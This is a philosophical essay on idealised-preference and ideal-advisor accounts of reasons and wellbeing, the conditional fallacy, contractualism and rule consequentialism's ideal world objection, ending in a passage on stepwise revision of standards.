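Imperfect self-control can lead to the opposite error, in which the analysis implies that someone should do something harmful. Michael Smith adapted the standard example from Gary Watson, and Southwood calls its main character Alma. Alma is a terrible loser at squash, and if she tries to shake hands after a defeat, she will hit her opponent in the face. An ideally rational Alma would be calm and want to shake hands. The simple analysis therefore implies that Alma should shake hands too, although she would do much better to leave the court and cool off.

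The analysis goes wrong about Lonnie because C includes information, and about Alma because C includes composure. Information alone would do no harm in Alma's case, since an Alma who knew all the facts and still had her temper could foresee the punch and might well want to stay away.

### Two general repairs

Suikkanen mentions two attempts to repair analyses of this kind on any subject, but assesses neither. In the first, Crispin Wright replaces the simple analysis with a "provisional equation", which applies only where the ideal conditions hold. For colour, the equation would be that if someone is looking at a thing in good light, then it is red if and only if it looks red. This is true of the chameleon, which really is red while people are watching it.

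The provisional equation for a person's good would be that if A is in C, then x is good for A if and only if A wants x. That seems right about Lonnie-Plus, who neither wants nor needs to see a pharmacist. But it implies nothing about Lonnie or anyone else who isn't in C, and if C is full information, nobody is in C. We could extend the verdict to Lonnie in cases where his being in C makes no difference to whether x is good for him, just as we can infer that a table was brown before we looked at it. But we'd already have to know whether being in C makes a difference. That is easy to tell for a visit to the pharmacist but much harder for a marriage or a religious vocation. A theorist trying to explain what it is for something to be good for someone can't take that knowledge for granted.

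David Lewis proposed the second general repair in work on dispositions such as fragility. His strategy is to hold the underlying causes constant while imagining the test conditions. The chameleon would look green in daylight if its skin stayed as it is now.

This strategy works well for Alma. We can give her full information while holding her temper constant, and she will probably want to leave the court. It works badly for Lonnie, because his ignorance is part of what makes asking good for him, and we can't fully inform him without removing it. So the strategy is useful only when the ideal conditions can be met without changing the features that make x good for the person. The theorist also has to decide which features to hold constant. If everything about Alma is held constant, the procedure returns her present preferences.

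### Asking the ideal self for advice

Railton and Smith keep the ideal self but change the question. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's place. For Smith, A has a reason to do something if and only if A+ would want A to do it in A's actual circumstances. Smith calls this the "advice model" and contrasts it with the "example model", on which A should do whatever A+ would want to do in A+'s own circumstances.

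The repair then gives the right answer in both cases. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a pharmacist but can want Lonnie to see one. The ideal Alma would happily shake hands herself, but she knows about the actual Alma's temper and wants her to walk away. The repair works because the person who wants and the person who acts are now in different situations, so improving the first doesn't change the second. Suikkanen notes that it can't help with colour, since there are no ideally rational chameleons to consult.

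The advisor has to treat some, but not all, of A's psychology as part of A's circumstances. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses Williams's example of a man who wants to drink from a glass of petrol because he thinks it's gin. His advisor should ignore this desire but take account of his desire for a gin and tonic. Tubert explains this by distinguishing *motivated* desires, which rest on other desires through reasoning, from *unmotivated* ones, which don't. In her example, a wish to take the number 5 bus is motivated by a wish to go to the beach, and should disappear if the bus doesn't go there. The wish to go to the beach may rest on no further desire. On her account, the advisor holds A's abilities and unmotivated desires constant.

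This gives a principled way to correct mistakes without replacing a person's aims. But Alma's urge to hit her opponent looks as unmotivated as a craving for pickles, another of Tubert's examples. An advisor who holds both constant still has to treat the craving as something to satisfy and the urge as something to plan around, and the distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires doesn't explain why.

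Railton's wording causes a further problem, because he asks what A+ would want if A+ were in A's condition. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, describes a man whose strongest desire is never to become stupider, and who would rather die than decline. A+ shares this desire. Being in A's condition would be a catastrophic decline for A+, so he would want to die if he were in A's place. That desire is no guide to what is good for A, who hasn't declined.

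The post credits the philosopher Liz Harman with two solutions. One is to fix what the desire refers to before idealising, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A. The other is for A+ to reason from the assumption that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. Either seems to work. Smith's version seems less vulnerable to the problem, because his advisor forms a wish about A without imagining himself falling into A's condition.

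### Fragile reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether cases like Lonnie's require an advisor. *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (Sobel 2001) uses such cases against Bernard Williams. Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if they could reach the conclusion to do it by sound deliberation from the motives they already have. Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if A has it and A+ lacks it. His example is a food with a "singular taste", which people are glad to have tried once and never want again. Someone who has never eaten it has a reason to try it, but their fully informed self, who knows the taste, has none. A reason is "superfragile" if nobody can have it and be motivated by it at the same time. Sobel thinks subjectivists about reasons should accept an ideal advisor account and give up Williams's condition.

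In *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, Robertson (2003) replies that fragile reasons don't refute Williams. Someone with a reason to look something up in the library can act on it once they realise they lack some information, and they can realise this without having the information. Similarly, the novice could learn from friends that the food is worth trying once. Full information would destroy these reasons, but sound deliberation needs only relevant information.

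Her reply about superfragile reasons is a point of logic. Let P be the claim that some consideration gives A a reason to act, and let Q be the claim that A, deliberating soundly, acts because of that consideration.

- Williams's condition is that if P is true, then Q is possible.
- Superfragility means that P and Q can't both be true at once.

These are compatible, just as a carpenter who used one nail might have used another, even though both couldn't have gone into the same hole. Robertson is right about the logic, but on this defence A's motivation can occur only in situations where the reason no longer exists, so the two are only weakly connected.

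Robertson's own example is harder for Williams. Emma has a brain condition that prevents all sound deliberation. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma clearly seems to have a reason to take it. Yet any version of her who could deliberate soundly, even about this single question, would refuse. So the fallacy can arise even when the idealisation is very modest. Robertson calls the case an apparent counterexample and leaves open whether it survives further scrutiny.

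The advice model handles Emma's case easily, because an ideal Emma can know that the pill would be a disaster for herself and still want the actual Emma to take it. Robertson's argument makes the advisor less necessary in everyday cases, where a theorist can require less information. But Emma's case shows that weaker requirements don't always solve the problem.

### Whether the advisor adds anything

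Steven Arkonovich argues that ideal advisor accounts are liable to an error closely related to the conditional fallacy. He defends deliberative accounts, which derive a person's reasons from what they would conclude or want if they deliberated well. He thinks advisor accounts can avoid the error only by accepting the main idea behind deliberative accounts, so they neither differ much from deliberative accounts nor improve much on them.

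Shemmer's labourer shows how such an error could occur. If we ask his mathematically trained self how the labourer should spend the afternoon, that self may recommend working on a hard maths problem. We asked about the labourer's circumstances, as the advice model requires, but the advisor's answer reflects interests that changed when he became informed.

The obvious remedy is to make the advisor start from the labourer's own interests, but then the advice is just what would best serve the labourer's aims, given the facts. That is close to Hubin's simple theory and needs no advisor. The 2007 blog post raises the same doubt about Railton, since it is hard to see what A+ contributes if A+ has the same ultimate aims as A.

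One answer is that the aims may legitimately change. A commenter on the post suggests that information could alter what A+ ultimately wants, and the post's author reports that Railton said much the same when asked. The author isn't satisfied, and imagines people in whom learning every fact about snails triggers a wish to count blades of grass. That wish, like the revulsion of Gibbard's diner, wouldn't show what is good for anyone. The commenter replies that we have little reason to think people are like that. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the new desire should count if they were.

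An advisor who keeps A's aims can report *corrected preferences* but seems dispensable. If the advisor's aims have changed, the advisor may report something closer to *reflective preferences*, and Rosati's doubt about the informed self's authority applies again. Imagining an advisor may still help us think about Alma's temper or Emma's pill, even if asking what would best serve each person's aims, given the facts, would give the same results.

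According to Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, Kate Manne holds that someone has a reason to do something only if they would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal conversation with an advisor. This advisor is a flesh-and-blood human being who is informed, rational, wise and good at getting through to people.

Hyun objects that a conversation with the advisor can remove the motive. His Ms. Introvert is lonely and has an excellent reason to phone an old friend, but any social contact exhausts her for weeks. After talking to the advisor, she would not want to phone anyone. Mrs. Prideful is hungry and has a reason to eat a snack. But if she met someone far more rational than herself, she would become too depressed to care about food.

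Manne's partial defence is to keep the conversation short. The man with the glass of petrol has a reason to find out what is in it, but would lose interest once his advisor told him. If the advisor says only that the drink isn't what he thinks it is, he will want to find out. Hyun accepts that this works for the petrol but points out that even the briefest conversation would exhaust Ms. Introvert. Smith's advisor avoids this problem by never speaking to her, and so can want her to phone her friend while she sits at home, still lonely and wanting company.

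### The same problem for agreements

Contractualists hold that right and wrong, or some part of morality, depend on an agreement about how to live. Suikkanen points out that if they relied on actual agreements, acts people disagree about, such as abortion, would be neither right nor wrong. Most contractualists therefore appeal to what people would accept under ideal conditions, which exposes them to the conditional fallacy.

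Southwood's own theory is an example. He holds that an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by a code that we would all agree to live by if we were perfectly deliberatively rational. Such people exchange information sincerely, try to persuade one another while staying open to persuasion, and examine their own attitudes. Suikkanen objects that they would never settle disagreements by coercion, and would all know this. They would have no use for a rule against coercion, and an extra rule would make their code harder to learn and teach. So they would probably leave it out, and on Southwood's theory, coercion among people like us would then not be wrong.

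Southwood doubts this, because a rule could make ideal people less likely to change and become tempted by coercion. Rules also express a community's values, so a society in which nobody was likely to commit torture might still want a rule against it because of what the rule conveys about the status of persons. Suikkanen asks whose values the ideal people would be expressing. If the values are ours, right and wrong depend on commitments we happen to have, but if they are the ideal people's own, it is unclear how we could find out what they are.

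Southwood thinks a different case is a bigger problem for his theory. Perfectly rational people would agree to settle their disputes by long, inclusive and perfectly rational discussion. The theory seems to imply that we must do so too. But we often don't have the time, can't gather everyone affected and aren't rational enough. If we try anyway, the loudest person may win.

The natural solution is for the ideal people to agree on a code for us. This raises a difficulty for contractualists that Smith doesn't face, because one person can want another to do something, but an agreement is a joint decision, and people can't decide how others are to live unless those others have authorised them to. We haven't authorised our ideal selves. Southwood answers this with conditional decisions. Someone can decide on Friday to take ibuprofen if they drink too much on Saturday. Similarly, ideal people can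 agree on the rules they would live by if they had our characteristics and circumstances.

This raises the opposite worry, which Southwood calls the "concessional fallacy", of adapting the standard too closely to people's actual faults. Suppose affluent people ought to give a certain share of their income to those in dire need, but hardly any do. Ideal people planning for our circumstances would know this, and might agree on a smaller share because it seems pointless to decide on something you know you won't do.

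In reply, Southwood distinguishes what we won't do from what we wouldn't do even if we had agreed to do it. Most people couldn't bowl a cricket ball at 160 kilometres an hour whatever they had agreed to, but they have no duty to. They could give more to charity, though, and sincerely accepting a rule that requires it would make them more disposed to try. This answers much of the worry, but people who sincerely accept a rule sometimes go on breaking it for years, and it isn't obvious that all of them are unable to keep it. Southwood allows for failure by adding rules for people who break other rules. For example, someone who shouts at their spouse has done wrong, but still ought to apologise and be especially kind afterwards.

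Suikkanen finds the fallacy in a second form of contractualism, inspired by T. M. Scanlon. Here we compare worlds that differ in which moral code everyone has adopted, and look for the code that leaves people with the least serious complaints about their lives. An act is wrong if that code forbids it. This gives the right result about coercion, since a world whose code permits coercion has victims. But the theory has trouble with Rick, who lies, cheats and steals but would like to be better, and who sees an advertisement for a course in virtue. Surely he ought to take it. In the worlds we compare, however, everyone has already adopted the code and is good enough not to need the course. A rule requiring it would never apply to anyone there and would be one more thing to learn, so the best code might well omit it.

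To fix this, Suikkanen stops assuming that everyone adopts the code. He adds rules to each code for how adults should teach it to children and what people must do if the teaching fails. He then compares the codes at a *fixed point*, where the share of people who accept them stays the same from one generation to the next.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 90 per cent of accepters' children come to accept a code, as do 40 per cent of other children. If the whole population accepts it at first, acceptance falls to 90 per cent in the next generation, then 85, then 82.5, and approaches 80. At that level, a fifth of the people are like Rick, so a requirement to improve one's character would have a purpose. More intensive teaching would raise acceptance, but Suikkanen expects that teaching intensive enough to reach everyone would itself be a serious burden, partly because it would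 restrict freedom of conscience. The repair therefore depends on his acknowledged assumption that no easy method of moral education would work on everyone.

### Why the advice should count

The advice model lets a theorist fix a standard in advance and still fit it to a person's circumstances. Alma's advisor can want her to shake hands when she is calm and to leave the court when she is furious. This advice can stay the same for years, even though what Alma should do changes with her mood.

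It is less clear why Alma should care what her advisor wants. On the example model, the ideal self would at least have the motive to do what Alma has reason to do. The advice model lacks that link, since the ideal Alma has no need to leave the court and the actual Alma may not want to. Critics, including Sobel and Robert Johnson, have therefore questioned whether it can preserve the connection between reasons and motivation that Williams wanted. Tubert argues that it can, because the advisor takes into account what Alma can do, including what she can recognise and respond to, and so won't advise anything she couldn't be motivated to do. Emma seems to be an exception, because she can swallow the pill but can't understand why she should.

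Even advice that a person can follow may have no authority over them. Williams tried to justify one part of the idealisation by claiming that every rational person has an interest in being correctly informed. Sobel replies that this interest could at most give people a reason to become informed, and wouldn't show that being informed is part of deliberating well. If every rational person wanted to look at great paintings, it wouldn't follow that deliberating well requires looking at them. Rosati's proposal, that the person must accept the ideal conditions as authoritative, would connect those conditions to the person, but some people may not accept them.

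Railton has an easier answer, because his theory treats Lonnie-Plus's wishes only as a sign of what is good for Lonnie. Lonnie has much the same reason to follow them as to follow a competent doctor's advice. Theorists who think that the advisor's wishes themselves create reasons can't give this answer, and they must still explain why someone calmer than Alma should settle what she has reason to do.

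## Fixed standards taken from an ideal world

A theorist can idealise a whole society instead of one person, such as a calmer Alma or a better-informed Lonnie. The theorist imagines worlds in which people generally accept one set of rules or another, finds the set that would make things go best, and judges acts in the actual world by those rules. This is *rule consequentialism*. According to its main rival, *act consequentialism*, the right act is the available one with the best consequences. Bishop Berkeley stated the basic idea of rule consequentialism in 1712. He thought the rules should serve the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*).

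*Solving the Ideal Worlds Problem* (Perl 2021) explains the appeal of taking standards from an ideal world with a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A small-town sheriff has no idea who committed a murder, but a lynch mob will hang five people unless the sheriff pins the crime on one. If nobody would ever find out, framing one person saves four lives overall, so act consequentialism seems to require it. Most people think it would be wrong. Rule consequentialists can explain why. A society is much better off when its members trust the courts, and that trust would collapse if sheriffs generally framed people whenever they could get away with it. One sheriff can't create or destroy that trust, so the explanation depends on what happens when many people follow a rule.

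Some versions of the theory imagine that people *comply* with a rule, meaning that they do what it requires. Others imagine that people *accept* it, so that it shapes their motives and reactions, though they may sometimes break it. Brad Hooker, whose book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) started much of the recent debate, uses acceptance and takes into account the difficulty of teaching the rules. A very demanding rule about charity might do great good, but teaching it might take so much effort and cause so much turmoil that a milder rule would do better overall.

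Kant's universal law test also uses an imagined world, since a person must consider whether they could will that everyone act on their principle. Derek Parfit revised the test to say that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. He argues that these are exactly the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best, as Nebel (2012) explains in *A Counterexample to Parfit's Rule Consequentialism*. On Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) claims that this view, suitably revised, would also support rule consequentialism. He calls the combination of Kantian, contractualist and rule consequentialist views the Triple Theory.

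### "Never use violence"

According to the *ideal world objection*, a rule that would have excellent results if everyone followed it can be disastrous to follow when others don't. Parfit illustrates this in *On What Matters* (2011) with the rule "never use violence". If everyone accepted this rule, nobody would attack anyone and nobody would need to fight back. Few rules about violence could do better, so a theory based only on universal acceptance seems to imply that violence is always wrong. But in the actual world some people are violent, and someone who follows the rule can't protect a child from them.

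Adding an exception to strict pacifism, such as "never use violence unless someone else is violent first, and then defend yourself", doesn't help, as Podgorski (2018) explains in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*. If everyone complies with the new rule, nobody is violent first, so the exception never applies and the results are the same as under strict pacifism. The results are also the same if the exception is "unless someone else is violent first, and then kill as many people as you can". If we imagine acceptance instead of compliance, strict pacifism may even do better, because it is simpler to teach.

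Perl thinks that even pacifists should object to this argument for pacifism. A serious pacifist considers the violence that really happens and still rejects violence as a response, but the theory supports pacifism by appeal to an imagined world without that violence. Perl compares this to Shope's conditional fallacy, since the imagined change removes the facts that made self-defence worth considering.

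More ordinary cases have the same structure. In one of Hooker's examples, ten people fall off a ship and ten others on deck could throw them lifejackets. If everyone on deck accepted a rule of throwing one each, all ten people in the water would be saved. But if nine of those on deck just stand there, the remaining person clearly ought to keep throwing.

### How many people accept the rules

Most rule consequentialists have responded by imagining worlds in which some people don't accept the rules. An invented example shows what difference this makes. It compares three rules:

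- *Pacifism*: never use violence.
- *Self-defence*: use violence only to stop an attack.
- *Rallying*: never hit an attacker, but whenever you hear someone call for help, run and stand in between.

Each number is the value of a world in which the stated share of people accept the rule and the rest are willing to use violence for gain.

| Rule | 100% accept | 90% accept | 50% accept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
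| Pacifism | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Self-defence | 95 | 80 | 60 | 78.3 |
| Rallying | 100 | 100 | 50 | 83.3 |

Self-defence loses a few points at full acceptance because people still learn to fight and sometimes mistake a friend for an attacker. Rallying works perfectly at 90 per cent acceptance, when a crowd always gathers, but at 50 per cent too few people come.

If everyone accepts the rule being compared, pacifism beats self-defence by 100 to 95. Hooker would compare the rules at 90 per cent acceptance, where self-defence wins by 80 to 40. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, describe 90 per cent as a compromise. It should be high enough to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everybody, and low enough to reveal the problems caused by people who reject them.

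Michael Ridge objects that 90 per cent is arbitrary and that rules chosen for that level of acceptance may work badly at others. For example, if 90 per cent of people have good moral views, trying to convert the rest may be arrogant and overzealous, but if only 60 per cent do, it may be a duty. He proposes choosing the rules with the highest average value across all levels of acceptance. Across the three levels in the table, self-defence has the higher average, 78.3 to 50.

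Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's code can handle Ridge's case because it includes general rules requiring people to do good for others and prevent disasters, up to a limit on self-sacrifice. If converting people would do enough good, those rules require it. They also cover the lifejackets, since neither rule lets people who have done their fair share stop just because others aren't helping. Hooker and Fletcher argue that Ridge's theory may lead to rules that become more demanding as fewer people accept them. Where almost nobody helps the poor, those who do would then have to make huge sacrifices.

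They also object that comparing just three codes at every whole percentage would take about 300 calculations, and that one unusual number can distort an average. In their example, which uses three levels of acceptance, code A has a value of 100 at every level, while code B has a value of 323 at full acceptance and −10 at the other two levels. B has the higher average, 101 to 100, although it is better only at full acceptance, which might never occur.

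Rallying raises the same problem in a milder form. It has the highest average, 83.3, and beats self-defence at 90 per cent acceptance, the level Hooker uses. But if half the people in a town accept the town's rule, rallying gives them a world worth 50 and self-defence one worth 60, so both Hooker's method and Ridge's pick the worse rule for that town.

Other choices of level don't clearly do better. Holly Smith considers judging each rule at the level where it works best, which leaves pacifism and rallying tied at 100. Parfit suggests choosing the rules that do best at every level, but no rule in the table does. In *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, Tobia describes averaging each rule's scores, weighted by how likely each level is. If full acceptance is impossible and there is a one in five chance of 90 per cent, self-defence scores 64 and rallying 60. If that chance rises to two in five,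 rallying wins by 70 to 68. This is a reasonable way to choose a rule before anyone knows how many people will accept it, but it is less helpful to a resident who already knows that half the town does.

Timothy Miller proposes calculating the level of acceptance from how people would teach and enforce the code, much as Suikkanen does with his stable share of accepters. Tobia answers that the same teaching can produce different levels, so the theorist still has to decide how to weigh those levels. A single percentage also doesn't specify who accepts the code. Podgorski's example is a rule that the wealthiest tenth should donate half their income. If 90 per cent of people accept it, the results depend on whether the other 10 per cent are the poorest or the wealthiest.

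### The distant world objection

Rallying has the highest average because of how well it would work if 90 per cent or more of the town accepted it. A resident who is being attacked can't bring that about, and it is hard to see why it should affect what she ought to do tonight. Podgorski thinks this is the real source of the ideal world objection. He argues that the same problem arises for any theory that bases what a person ought to do on an evaluation of worlds that differ from ours in ways that aren't up to that person, whether or not those worlds are ideal. He calls this the *distant world objection*.

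To generalise the point, he invents "utility landmines", devices that do nothing until some exact condition holds. A goodmine then produces unimaginable benefits, and a badmine produces misery and destroys the universe. Suppose a goodmine goes off only if everyone accepts the rule "do a jumping jack at noon every day", and a badmine goes off if anyone does a jumping jack at noon when not everyone accepts the rule. Hardly anyone accepts it. If a theory assesses rules only by what would happen if everyone accepted them, it selects this rule because of the goodmine. It therefore requires each of us to do a jumping jack at noon, which would set off the badmine and destroy the universe.

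Lowering the level to 90 per cent doesn't help, because we can set the goodmine to go off at 90 per cent instead. Averaging doesn't help either, since a goodmine that goes off at every level above 80 per cent would outweigh any disaster at the actual level. Nor does Hooker's rule about preventing disasters, if the goodmine requires people to accept the jumping-jack rule without exceptions. Any code with an exception for disasters then wouldn't set off the goodmine, so it would score lower.

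Podgorski thinks common sense supports three claims about such devices. We shouldn't set off a badmine if we can avoid it without doing something worse. We shouldn't pass up a goodmine unless setting it off has a comparably serious moral downside. And what we ought to do shouldn't depend on "duds", which are mines that none of our actions could set off or force other people to deal with. The theories above violate all three claims.

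A rule consequentialist might reply that moral rules are for normal worlds, which contain no such machines. Podgorski finds this ad hoc, because we do count the effects of other machines when we evaluate rules, and because the mines only exaggerate a familiar pattern. Universal pacifism has great benefits that disappear when a few people are violent, much as a goodmine fails to go off. The reply gives some reason to discount the size of the disasters in his examples, but rallying leads to the wrong choice even without mines.

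In *The ideal worlds objection*, a survey of the debate, Rumbold (2024) counts Kant's law of nature formula and Scanlon's contractualism among the theories at risk. On one popular reading of Kant, a principle fails if its aim would be frustrated in a world where everyone acted on it, and a dud could determine whether that happens. For contractualists, a dud could make a world where people have agreed to some rules more or less attractive. Podgorski exempts Rawls, whose theory concerns which institutions are just. Someone can use an imagined world to judge an institution without concluding that each person should act now as if the institution existed.

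Liam Murphy, a philosopher of law, rejects the whole approach for a related reason. Legislators can reasonably consider what would happen if people obeyed a proposed law, because enforcement and acceptance will make most people obey it, but a moral theorist who proposes a rule has no assurance that most people will follow it. Murphy concludes that morality is not a kind of imaginary lawmaking, and that the effects a rule would have if people accepted it are morally irrelevant.

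Nebel's counterexample to Parfit also shows how much depends on those effects. In Nebel's Indifference World, people have moral beliefs, but these never motivate them, so accepting one principle has the same results as accepting any other. Either no principle is best and nothing is wrong there, or all of them are best and people ought to follow contradictory rules, including rules that require torture. Both results seem absurd, since torture would hurt as much there as here. Hooker can avoid the problem because, for him, accepting a rule includes being motivated to follow it. Nebel argues that Parfit can't, because Parfit thinks that believing a principle is enough to accept it, and that people can have moral beliefs without being motivated to act on them.

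### Perl's Patterned View

Perl responds by judging rules by what happens in the actual world rather than in imagined ones. On his *Patterned View*, the right rules are those with the most moral value among the sufficiently general ones. A rule's value is the total actual good minus the total actual bad that results from acts the rule classifies as right.

In the sheriff's case, a rule in favour of fair trials gets credit for public trust in the courts, because fair trials sustain that trust. A rule in favour of secret scapegoating gets credit only for the lives that scapegoating has saved. Perl assumes that trust is worth more, so the first rule is better and the sheriff must not frame anyone, even though this frame-up would save lives. Without the requirement of generality, the best rule would be that everyone except me must hold fair trials, since that rule would get credit for both the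 trust and the lives I save.

This seems odd at first, because the fair-trial rule ignores the good that scapegoating does. Perl argues that a person's everyday and more reflective moral judgments should appeal to the same reasons. Someone who resented the sheriff for framing an innocent man, but counted the four lives saved as a moral success when choosing rules, would be both resentful and glad on the same moral grounds.

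Duds don't affect the Patterned View, because they never produce any actual good or bad. But the view might simply endorse whatever people already do. If nobody had ever helped strangers abroad, no good would have come of helping them, so a rule requiring it might seem to have no support. Perl replies that a rule about saving only those nearby isn't general enough. The eligible rule, which Perl takes from Peter Singer, is to prevent deaths whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The good done by rescues near home counts in favour of this demanding rule. The reply depends on the account of generality, which Perl leaves partly open.

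*Does the Patterned View Avoid the Ideal Worlds Objection?* (Rumbold, 2024) argues that it doesn't. Two contestants on a game show can win money for a charity that saves lives. They save the most people if both press green, fewer if both press red, and nobody if they press different buttons. All previous pairs have pressed green. Today my partner truthfully announces that he won't, so I should obviously press red. But the lives that earlier contestants saved all count in favour of a rule of pressing green, so the Patterned View seems to imply that I should press green and save nobody.

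Perl could prefer a conditional rule, such as "press green unless others are pressing red, and then press red". It would get the same credit for past successes and avoid today's failure. Rumbold replies by imagining that, years from now, someone sets off a landmine by following the conditional rule. That disaster is actual, so it counts against the rule, and the Patterned View again requires me to press green today. Rumbold concludes that imaginary worlds were not the problem. Past successes and future disasters are real, but they are as far beyond my control today as anything in an imagined world.

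Rumbold also finds a problem that traditional rule consequentialists don't have. Suppose most of the harm of an affair comes from its discovery. A rule that approves only of affairs that stay secret would then be judged on the pleasure and little of the pain, so the Patterned View might approve of them. Perl could object that such a rule isn't general enough, but it doesn't refer to particular people.

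In *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, which predates Rumbold's articles, Perl defends views that rely on actual patterns against a different kind of example. Gideon Rosen imagined a gremlin that would cause havoc if everyone agreed on a decent morality, but that does nothing because people never agree. Perl accepts that such a gremlin can't change what is right, and that this counts against theories that use imagined worlds. But suppose the gremlin actually causes a new disaster for each person who rejects the morals of Caligula's aristocracy. A theory based on actual patterns might then imply that beating slaves is permissible.

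Perl argues that our confidence that it isn't permissible is no evidence against the theory. Individuals can't work out how moral truths would change if the facts were very different, just as they don't know as well as a development economist how a society would fare under different rules about bodily integrity. Perl says rule consequentialists already have to accept this, because they rely on ordinary moral judgments without having done the economics, so they need another account of why those judgments are reliable. Perl's example, based on an idea from Mill, is that communities have learned over generations which rules work well. No community has had to deal with active gremlins, so on this account our conviction about them may be an illusion that persists, like the bent look of a pencil in water. Perl thinks the Millian account fails, but argues that any account rule consequentialists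 could accept would also answer the gremlin objection.

This is a fair reply to the gremlin example, though Perl admits that rule consequentialists may be unable to explain why moral judgments count as evidence at all. It is a much weaker reply to Rumbold's game show. People have plenty of experience with partners who refuse to cooperate, so if generations of practice make any moral judgments reliable, the judgment that I ought to press red should be among them.

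### Updating the rules to fit what people do

A theorist could instead keep comparing possible codes but update the result, judging each rule at its current level of acceptance. In the notation Sₜ = I(Pₜ), the data Pₜ would then include that level. In the town where half the people accept the rule, this correctly gives self-defence. If acceptance later rises to 90 per cent, the standard changes to rallying.

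This fixes the mistake in the table, but a figure for the whole town may be wrong for a particular street. Suppose everyone on one street accepts rallying. A resident attacked there should shout for her neighbours, although the figure for the town favours hitting back. The theorist could use figures for each street, but the neighbours may be away tonight, so the figures would also have to account for the time.

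Podgorski shows that judging rules by what happens when people comply with them can lead back to act consequentialism. Suppose the best code requires the resident to do something that wouldn't have the best consequences in her exact circumstances. A second code could be identical except that, in those exact circumstances, it requires her to do whatever has the best consequences. If the theory counts what happens in those circumstances, the second code is better, so the first wasn't the best. The same argument applies to every other situation, so the theory ends up giving the same verdicts as act consequentialism. If the theory doesn't count what happens in those circumstances, it can leave out a danger she actually faces, such as a landmine at her feet.

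Versions that use acceptance can resist the collapse, because nobody could teach a code with a separate exception for every situation. Hooker and Fletcher make a similar point about codes with a different rule for each percentage of acceptance, which would be very hard to learn. But a code simple enough to teach will sometimes give the wrong answer in a particular situation. Updating the code more often makes such mistakes rarer, but they can still happen because the code has to stay simple.

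The two central cases place conflicting requirements on the theory. The right answer about pacifism depends on what one person's act would do here and now, but reaching the right answer about the sheriff requires setting aside the fact that this frame-up would save four lives and do no damage to public trust. The more closely the rules fit the sheriff's actual situation, the harder it is to explain why he shouldn't frame anyone.

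An updating standard can also keep people with a worse rule. Self-defence is the better rule while half the town accepts it, so the standard never recommends rallying, even though everyone would be better off if 90 per cent accepted rallying. Podgorski's point about Rawls suggests that we could avoid this by using imagined worlds to judge institutions and actual consequences to judge acts. The town's schools could then have good reason to teach rallying while a resident under attack has good reason to hit back. This handles the violence cases well, but it gives up the rule consequentialist's explanation of why the sheriff's own act is wrong.

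### Whose preferences value the ideal world

The numbers in the table measure how good each world is. If that means how well each world satisfies people's preferences, the numbers depend on whose preferences the theorist uses. People brought up as pacifists might give a pacifist world the full 100. People today might give it only 90, because they enjoy boxing and take pride in being able to defend their families. If they still give self-defence 95, self-defence beats pacifism even at full acceptance. The ideal world objection then wouldn't arise, but only because the theorist consulted people today rather than people brought up as pacifists.

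Judging each code by the preferences it would instil is risky because people raised under it may like their own world best. A code could also score well by teaching people to want very little, as institutions sometimes do. Parfit's theory contains a partial safeguard because, as Nebel explains, Parfit judges outcomes without counting the rightness or wrongness of the acts that lead to them. So pacifists can't raise their world's score on the grounds that violence is wrong, but their simple dislike of boxing can still count.

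Using present preferences has the opposite fault. Slaveholders would count the loss of their slaves as a serious harm in a world without slavery. Hooker's formula reduces this bias in its estimate of costs, because it considers the cost of teaching the rules to each new generation. Hooker and Fletcher assume that infants are always born about equally selfish, and they exclude future generations whose natures have been changed by genetic engineering or similar technology. Newborns give the theory a starting point that no moral code has shaped, but they have no opinion about boxing or family honour, so their preferences can't be used to judge how good the resulting worlds are.

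A theorist could instead ask what people today would prefer if they fully understood both worlds. That would correct some mistakes, such as the belief that life without violence must be dull. But Sobel's doubts about comparing lives from the inside would apply again, since few people today know what it is like to grow up never having considered hitting anyone. The remaining option is to rank worlds by objective goods, such as health, friendship and knowledge. The theorist would then not have to choose whose preferences to consult, but the ranking would no longer show what anyone prefers.

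## Standards revised step by step

Full-information theorists and rule consequentialists choose an idealising procedure first and then apply it to a person or a society. On stepwise views, each improved self helps to choose the next improvement. Suppose Nora has a quick temper and wants only to be calmer. Once she is calmer, she notices how rarely she listens to people and decides to become a better listener. A year of listening to her sister then persuades her to make up her mind about hard questions by talking them over with others, rather than thinking them through alone.

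This is an updating standard with a revisable procedure, Sₜ = Iₜ(Pₜ). If the process ends, it ends at a fixed point, where Nora no longer wants to change her preferences or her procedure. She might really go through the steps, or a philosopher might imagine them and use what she would want at the end as a standard for her present self.

The main argument for revising standards step by step is that a fixed procedure can't correct mistakes built into it. Suppose Nora decides at twenty that feelings only cloud judgment, and so that what is good for her is whatever she would want if she felt nothing. At forty, she learns through grief how much a friend mattered to her, but under her procedure that lesson counts as a distortion. Repeating the procedure every year with fresh data won't help, because it excludes the same kind of evidence each time.

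In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) makes a similar argument about whole societies. People once thought slavery was normal and harmless, and people today may be doing things that will horrify their descendants. Anyone who lays down a final list of moral principles therefore risks making the mistakes of their own time permanent.

But Nora could also change her procedure for the worse, so a stepwise theory has to explain what makes a change an improvement.

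### Three ways of choosing the procedure

Carlsmith examines this problem for theories on which idealised attitudes make things valuable. On these theories, we can't test a procedure by whether it finds an independent truth, which is the difficulty Enoch raised.

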